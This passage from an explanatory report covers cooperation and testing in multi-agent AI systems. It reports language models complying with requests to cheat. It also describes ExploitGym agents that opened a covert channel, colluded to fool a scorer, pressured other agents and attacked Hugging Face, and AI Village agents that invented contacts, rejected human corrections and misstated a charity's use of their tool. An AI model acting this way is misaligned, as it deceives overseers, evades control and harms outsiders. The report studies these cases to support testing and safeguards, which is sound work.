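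Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. Someone who writes a rule to report a 6 after rolling a 1 has spelled out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. A slider for the altruism weight works much like that dial. A user can set it to 0.2 without mentioning anyone who will lose, but has to mention Nadia to write an instruction to run Omar's checks even if her tests fail. The slider might therefore make a selfish choice easier, though the experiment didn't test an altruism slider.

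In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for machines and those for people. The machines were much more likely to comply. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a similar one about declaring taxable income, even though refusing cost them money.

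The best safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions. With only a general reminder about honesty, every model except GPT-4 still usually complied with dishonest requests. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

People may also seek out agents that cheat. In an additional study, participants who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest ones, which suggests developers could win customers by making their agents less honest.

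### Why delegation can push behaviour either way

People who set an agent's behaviour in advance are less tempted by immediate rewards, and if they then leave the agent alone, they can't react angrily during the game. Both effects favour cooperation. But delegation also distances people from the agent's actions, and it can replace a human assistant with a machine that usually carries out instructions the assistant might refuse.

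Which effects dominate depends partly on the task. In the shared-fund game, a selfish choice could ruin the person who made it, while lying about a die roll simply paid more. The interface also matters. People who programmed cars or chose contributions selected particular actions, which is most like writing rules in the die-roll study. But people who wrote rules in that study were still less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves.

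Evidence from other studies is also mixed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite work in which people designed agents for negotiation or trading that were more selfish than people usually are. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a simulation in which people could delegate or act for themselves, and selecting a ready-made agent was most beneficial in the long run. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023), Shirado and Christakis had 150 pairs of people steer robotic vehicles remotely. Automatic braking made people more likely to give way, but reciprocity could collapse when machines handled more of the coordination.

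### When users keep control

A language-model agent may help a group most when its user interferes as little as possible. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choose Your Agent* with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different private values for the colours and tried to end with chips worth more than their starting set. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two decided whether to accept.

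Everyone played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An *advisor* suggested a move for the player to accept or change, a *coach* commented on the player's own idea, and a *delegate* acted for the player. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

The advisor was the favourite of 44% of players, while only 19% preferred the delegate. Yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. The model's proposals created more joint value than people's own in every version, but players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored them. Use of the delegate also raised the gains of players who didn't use it, by 21.6%.

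Because the same model gave every kind of help, the result is better evidence about control than about collective goals. An agent bargaining for its own user can help the others by finding trades that suit both sides. In a game with free-riding, an equally skilful delegate could leave the others worse off by pursuing its user's interests.

### Personal and mandatory settings for self-driving cars

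Philosophers and psychologists have debated who should decide whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash protects its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. A *personal ethics setting* lets each owner decide, while a *mandatory ethics setting* is a single choice that the law imposes on everyone.

The argument for a mandatory setting has the same structure as the settings game. Suppose that setting a car to minimise total deaths raises its owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million and lowers the combined risk to everyone else by 3 in a million. Each owner is safer with a car that protects its passengers first, whatever the others choose. But if every car were set to minimise total deaths, and the risks were spread evenly, each person's risk would be 2 in a million lower than if every car put its passengers first. Matching would help little here, because a car has no time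 to check whether a pedestrian also owns a car set to minimise total deaths.

Surveys suggest that people feel this conflict. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, describes six online studies in which participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* reports, from about 2,000 responses, that 76% of these participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But when they rated their willingness to buy from 1 to 100, a car that protected them and their family scored 50 and one that would sacrifice them scored 19. The paper concludes that letting people choose freely would create a collective action problem that requires laws to solve. It also warns that owners might program their cars to save people like themselves.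 Users could similarly misuse an agent's conflict rules, for example by favouring colleagues.

Defenders of personal settings can reply that the choice concerns the owner's life, and that people reasonably disagree about whom a car should protect. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let owners accept extra risk for others' sake, but a weaker reason to let them impose risk on pedestrians, who have no say in the setting. The law could therefore require a minimum level of consideration for others and let owners choose any setting above it.

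A mandate can also defeat its own purpose, because the participants said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required the life-saving setting. Suppose each million self-driving cars prevents 50 deaths a year by driving more safely than people, and the mandatory setting prevents one more. The mandate then increases deaths if it reduces sales by more than about 2%. An operator that forces a high altruism weight on its users takes a similar risk if they can switch to a service that doesn't.

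The conflict may be milder than the purchase ratings suggest. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier research in which people who imagined being the passenger were more self-protective, but most still favoured sacrificing the passenger. However, what people say about an imagined crash is weak evidence of what they would buy.

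### Agents that tune their own weights

In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) let agents adjust the weights on self, team and whole-group rewards that earlier experiments with the Cleanup game had kept fixed. Each agent learns at two speeds. A fast part learns when to pick apples and when to clean the river. A slow part raises or lowers the weights in steps of 0.2, or leaves them unchanged, based on the reward from the last 96 episodes.

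Six agents in three teams began with all their weight on the whole group. They averaged a reward of 320 by the end of training, compared with 264 for agents whose weights stayed on the whole group. In the run the researchers examined closely, three agents began by cleaning and three by picking. One cleaner later became a picker, and this division of two cleaners and four pickers was more productive. The agents ended up with different weights, but their rewards were still fairly equal. They did slightly worse than agents that put all their weight on their own team from the start.

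The researchers ran only four trials of each version and call the results preliminary. All the agents also started fully collective, so the experiment can't show whether selfish agents would learn to share.

The slow part is trained to raise the agent's own reward, which could recreate the dilemma between users. Radke and Tilbury's sharing rule provides some protection. An agent contributes to the group's pool in proportion to its group weight and draws from it in the same proportion. If one of six agents lowers this weight from 1 to 0.8 while the others stay at 1, its share of the pool falls from 16.7% to 13.8%. This discourages a cleaner from lowering its weight, since it has few apples of its own. A picker that earns far more than average can still gain by keeping its apples. A designer who owns all six agents can test whether tuning raises the total reward, but separate users would need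 limits on how far each agent can change its weight.

### Setting defaults, limits and responsibility

For the simulated computing cluster, the operator might choose the following rules. The numbers are only a starting point for testing.

| Setting | Who decides | Permitted choices | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on group welfare | Each user, starting from a default of 0.5 | 0.4 to 1 | Every user and agent |
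| Data sharing | Each user | Priority and expected token use are required, and reasons are optional | Only the agents that receive the data |
| Rule for clashes | The operator | One rule for everyone | Every user and agent |
| Automatic tuning | Each user can turn it on | Up to 0.1 above or below the user's weight, within the permitted range | The user and the operator |

Many users will never change the default setting, so it should work when everyone keeps it. Agents should also be able to stop cooperating with those that don't cooperate. If some agents in the pausing game cooperate only with matching agents, the selfish setting is advantageous only when more than 60% of agents pause for everyone. Agents that always put others first may not earn people's cooperation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* finds that people cooperate with language-model agents as much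 as with other people when the agents act fairly, but not when they act selfishly or altruistically.

**Permitted ranges.** The minimum weight of 0.4 is the threshold from the pausing game. A narrow range may work better than a wide one with the same average. In the traffic simulations of *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, courtesy was more effective when all vehicles were equally courteous, at least for two of the five strategies tested. The range should still allow for people such as Rosa, who are happy to give way more than the rules require.

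Other agents need to see the weight an agent gives the collective goal, but not the reasons for it. The operator should publish the weight the software actually uses, because a user could announce one number and give the agent another. The operator should also compare users' stated priorities with what later happened, since exaggerating a job's importance has the same effect as lowering the weight.

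**Commitment periods.** If a user can switch to the selfish setting and others notice only after the next round, the user gains 2 in that round. Announcing changes before they take effect removes this gain. On the cluster, weights could stay fixed from the first job until morning. Users should still be able to stop their agents in an emergency, but stopping an agent should also stop its jobs. Otherwise, a user could switch the agent off and keep using the budget without giving way to anyone. For individual decisions, Zhu and colleagues suggest letting an agent act unless its user vetoes the action within a set time.

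**Accountability.** Each party should answer for the choices it controls. The developer is responsible for making the agent follow its settings, the operator for the default, the range and the clash rule, and the user for choices within the range and for what they tell the agent. A user who turns on automatic tuning remains responsible for the result, provided the operator has explained the limits. The software should log every change and who made it, because people's impressions can be wrong. In the failed groups that mixed people and agents in the shared-fund game, 80% of the people thought people had contributed more, but the agents had contributed slightly more. Before a user lowers the weight, the software could also show them what the new setting would have done the night before, such as cancelling six of Nadia's test runs to finish Omar's checks. The user would then find it harder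 to claim they hadn't known the effect of the change.

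## Testing for harmful group effects before and after release

The settings suggested for the simulated cluster were only starting points. An operator can test them by running the whole group of agents many times in simulation and comparing the results with those of simpler designs. Some harms will still appear only after release, when the agents deal with real users and outsiders.

### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

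Testing agents one at a time doesn't show whether they miss the same errors. Suppose three agents each check a payment for errors, and each misses 10% of them when tested alone. All three will miss the same error only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model that miss the same errors.

Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably infer a group's behaviour from its members. They cite an experiment in which populations of agents developed strong collective biases although the individual agents had none. Tests on small groups can also mislead, because a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents may break down in a large group, where agents can learn to go first by flooding the channel.

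### Four baselines

Each baseline should use the same model, and the group designs should also face the same scenarios with the same total computing budget.

| Baseline | What it shows |
|---|---|
| One agent with one user's request and no other agents | Whether the agent can do the job at all |
| One coordinator for all the users | What the model can do with every request in one place |
| Separate agents that can't send messages | What happens when agents affect one another only through the shared resource |
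| Separate agents that can send messages | Whether communication helps or hurts |

The last two setups differ only in whether the agents exchange messages, so comparing them isolates the effect of communication. A coordinator and a team differ in goal, data and control all at once, so comparing them doesn't show which of these caused a difference in results.

The tester should also check that the silent agents aren't exchanging messages indirectly, such as through a shared file or log. A run without agents is worth adding if the system does something even when no agent acts, as the cluster does.

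### Changing one thing at a time

Starting from the design they plan to release, testers can vary five things.

| What to vary | Example settings | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 4, 8, 16, 32 | Work and resources per user |
| Share of selfish agents | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% | The instructions for each type |
| Altruism weight | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | Data and powers |
| Shared data | None, totals, priorities, everything | Goals and powers |
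| Mixture of models | All A, all B, half of each, one B among As | Instructions and tools |

If the number of agents doubles but the budget doesn't, the test measures the effects of scarcity as well as group size. The middle settings matter because the worst results may occur there. On some road networks, for example, altruistic cars do the most harm when they make up half of the traffic.

Testing every combination of these settings would take 1,024 versions, while changing one setting at a time takes only 16. The shorter method can miss settings that cause trouble only in combination. In an earlier example, evening reports helped cooperative searchers but made selfish ones do less, so a tester who tried the reports only with cooperative agents would have approved them. A few combinations that are likely to occur in practice are therefore worth testing too.

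Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because agents in the same run influence one another. If a harm occurs in 5% of runs, a tester who does ten runs has a 60% chance of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs 59 runs.

### Five measures for four users

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev share a server with ten free hours a night, and each asks for five. An hour is worth 8 points to Ana, 5 to Ben, 3 to Chloe and 2 to Dev. The best plan gives Ana and Ben five hours each, for a total of 65 points. A tester compares agents with individual goals to agents with a collective goal.

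| User | Points per hour | Hours with individual goals | Hours with a collective goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The group scores 49 points with individual goals and 63 with the collective goal. Dividing each by 65 gives the *share of the best achievable outcome*.

*Jain's fairness index*, which network engineers use to judge how evenly users share a resource, is

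J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² ÷ [n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

Here n is the number of users and x is what each receives, in this case the fraction of requested hours. With individual goals, the fractions are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so J = 2² ÷ (4 × 1.04) = 0.96. With the collective goal, they are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so J = 2² ÷ (4 × 1.68) = 0.60. The index is 1 when everyone receives the same amount and 1/n when one user gets everything.

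The other three measures are counts from the logs. An agent *takes part* if it does anything to change the schedule. An *action against another user's wishes* is one that that user has refused or would have had to approve. For *harm to outsiders*, suppose the server also runs a public help page, which sometimes fails when heavy jobs are running.

| Measure | Individual goals | Collective goal |
|---|---|---|
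| Share of the best achievable outcome | 75% | 97% |
| Jain's fairness index | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Agents that took part | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Actions against another user's wishes | 0 | 1 |
| Failed visits to the help page, per 1,000 | 2 | 9 |

The collective goal raises total welfare by 29% but makes the outcome much less fair, and Dev gets nothing. Guaranteeing everyone one hour would be a reasonable compromise. The best plan under that rule gives Ana five hours, Ben three and the others one each. It scores 60 points, only three fewer than the collective agents, and raises the index to 0.69.

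Testers have to read the index alongside the total, because it would also be 1 if everyone received six minutes. The index also depends on what they measure and over what period. Calculated from points instead of fractions of hours, it would be 0.70 and 0.49. Over four nights, it would stay at 0.60 if Dev came last every night, but it would rise to 1 if the four users took turns in each position, because each would then have ten hours.

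The last two counts should have their own limits, set before testing begins. Otherwise a high total could hide them, as it could hide the jobs that agents cancelled without consent in *Worse Together*.

### From simulation to release in stages

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) propose a way to analyse such risks when one organisation controls every agent. They warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" and identify six ways a group can fail. The last column of the table lists tests an operator could run on the cluster for each type of failure.

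| Failure | What happens | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's error spreads and grows | Give one agent a wrong token count and see who acts on it |
| Communication failures | Agents lose or misread messages, or talk in circles | Delay a tenth of the messages |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | Give every agent the same ambiguous rule, then mix models |
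| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce an error instead of checking it | Have two agents state a falsehood and see whether a third checks |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know, want or will do | Tell only Nadia's agent about her review and see whether it tells the others |
| Mixed motives | Individually rational choices add up to a poor result | Shrink the budget |

Because scientists understand language models poorly, Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with observational data, comparisons with baselines and *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. The tests should expose people to possible harm only gradually. On the cluster, the agents could first handle invented requests, then replay past nights, then make recommendations without being able to cancel anything. After that, they could control a tenth of the real budget,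 and finally all of it. The operator would move to the next stage only if the results stayed within the limits.

The method covers finding and measuring possible failures. Reid and colleagues leave the operator to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on the organisation and the use. They also focus more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones, because in 2025 most of the risk to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough. A tester today should give more weight to agents that deliberately get around controls, as some did in July 2026.

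### Judging whether a group acts as one agent

Separate agents can sometimes behave like a single agent with a goal that none of them has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. A group can pass this test without a leader or a shared objective.

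Their main example is a common kind of learning program with two parts. The *critic* is trained to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The *actor* is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part is trained to maximize the reward directly, but the program as a whole acts as if that were its goal.

The test needs a safeguard because any behaviour is consistent with an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so describing an agent this way predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with the circumstances.

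This suggests that a tester can change the circumstances and see which description predicts the agents' response. In the earlier market, three sellers pay $10 for a product, 20 customers would pay up to $20 and another ten would pay up to $13. A single seller would charge $20. If the 20 customers would pay only up to $14, a single seller would drop the price to $13, because 30 sales at a profit of $3 each earn $90, while 20 sales at $4 each earn $80. Competing sellers would charge about $10 in both cases. If three separate agents move from $20 to $13, they are behaving like one seller, even if each has instructions to maximise only its own profit and they have never exchanged a message.

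One successful prediction could be luck, so the tester should try several changes. The test also doesn't show whether the group is harmful, since a harmless group could pass it too.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

In November 2026, i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* described agents that sacrificed their own chances to help a group. The events took place in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own account in August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI.

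OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

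ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks worked together to find a general way of fooling the automated scorer. Some of their experiments put the experimenting agent's own task at risk. For example, agents tried to crash their targets to see whether the system would load easier replacements. An agent whose experiment failed would have had no way to recover its target.

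Coordinating agents appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. The recruiters sometimes put considerable pressure on these agents. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after others urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not determine how its experiment turned out. Another agent had proposed a way to send the group information about the scorer, but it withdrew from its own experiment minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

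These cases show that agents with separate tasks can take risks for one another without their developer telling them to. The cases are weaker evidence of strong altruism, because many of the volunteers had seen the answer to their task by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to disqualify them. Suppose such an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. By the formula from the first section, c = 0.01 and b = 1, so an altruism weight of 0.01 would be enough for it to volunteer.

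However, OpenAI had not built the check the agents expected into the scorer, so they could have passed by submitting the answer they already had. Some may therefore have given up much more than they realised.

Motives are harder to establish. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The classifiers listed helping other agents or the group as a reason for 21 of them, and getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason for 97. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. They noticed no free-riding.

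The account doesn't show how often agents made such sacrifices, or whether the sacrifices helped. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model involved and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, for their analysis.

The cause is also unknown. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, so they may have taken other agents' requests as instructions. Sociology researcher Or Rubin, whose analysis i24NEWS reported, suggests three explanations: a trained tendency to agree, examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, and training that rewards a group's success. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. A first step would be to make the same request once in some trials and repeatedly in others, to see how much the pressure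 matters.

More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined an attack on an outsider, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. The group would still have looked healthy by some of the measures above, because participation was high and the agents helped one another.

### The AI Village

Since April 2025, the AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, has let agents pursue open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. The project began with four agents running two hours a day. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account, reports 27 agents running eight hours a day. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) gives the cost as about $50,000 a year.

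Long observation has revealed problems that a short test might miss. When the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that every agent came to believe in the list, and that the search for it wasted more than eight hours. On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist. Kozobarich reports that when people told them so, they took the correction as gaslighting and trusted their own records.

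The agents' behavior also affected outsiders. The charity Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection of a tool the agents had built, and the agents recorded the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries.

Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It runs only one copy of each model, so an odd habit could come from the model or from something that copy stored in its memory. Comparing one year with the next can also mislead. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 a year later, although they had become much more capable. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to weaker public interest, partly because people could no longer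 join the agents' chat.

The organisers have made a few informal comparisons. A single agent pursuing one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group. In a contest to win games, agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the contest without the group chat, agents stuck with whatever game they had found first. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* announced that AI Digest has released more than a year of the agents' records, so other researchers can now look for further patterns.

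### What to watch for after release

One well-documented case is enough to show that a problem can happen, and its logs may contain clues to how it happened. Without a comparison group, one case can't show how often the problem occurs, what caused it, or whether another design would have avoided it.

An operator can create a comparison group after release. On the cluster, the operator could apply a new sharing rule on 30 of 60 nights, chosen at random. The rule should cover every agent on those nights, because the behaviour of agents with the rule would also affect any agents without it.

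Some problems need a response before any such trial is finished. The table suggests what to change first.

| Signal | Change first | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The total is high, but the same user loses every night | Goal | Guarantee each user a minimum |
| Agents know that another user's need is greater but still put their own user's minor jobs first | Goal | Raise the altruism weight |
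| Several agents repeat a claim that comes from one source | Data | Attach the source and check it |
| Agents receive important facts after they have acted | Data | Hold the action until they have read their messages |
| A smaller share of agents acts as the group grows | Control | Make one agent responsible for the whole |
| Agents overrule a human correction | Control | Have the software enforce the correction |
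| Agents open an unapproved channel or harm an outsider | Control | Suspend their access and close the channel |

When outsiders are at risk, the operator should restrict the agents' powers before looking for the cause. New instructions may not stop them, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

When there is time to investigate, an operator can replay the night to find out whether an agent lacked information or has a problem with its goal. For example, if Omar's agent ran his dashboard checks while Nadia's tests failed, the operator can tell the agent about her review in the replay. If the agent now pauses the checks, it lacked that information. If it still runs them, the operator should look at its goal.
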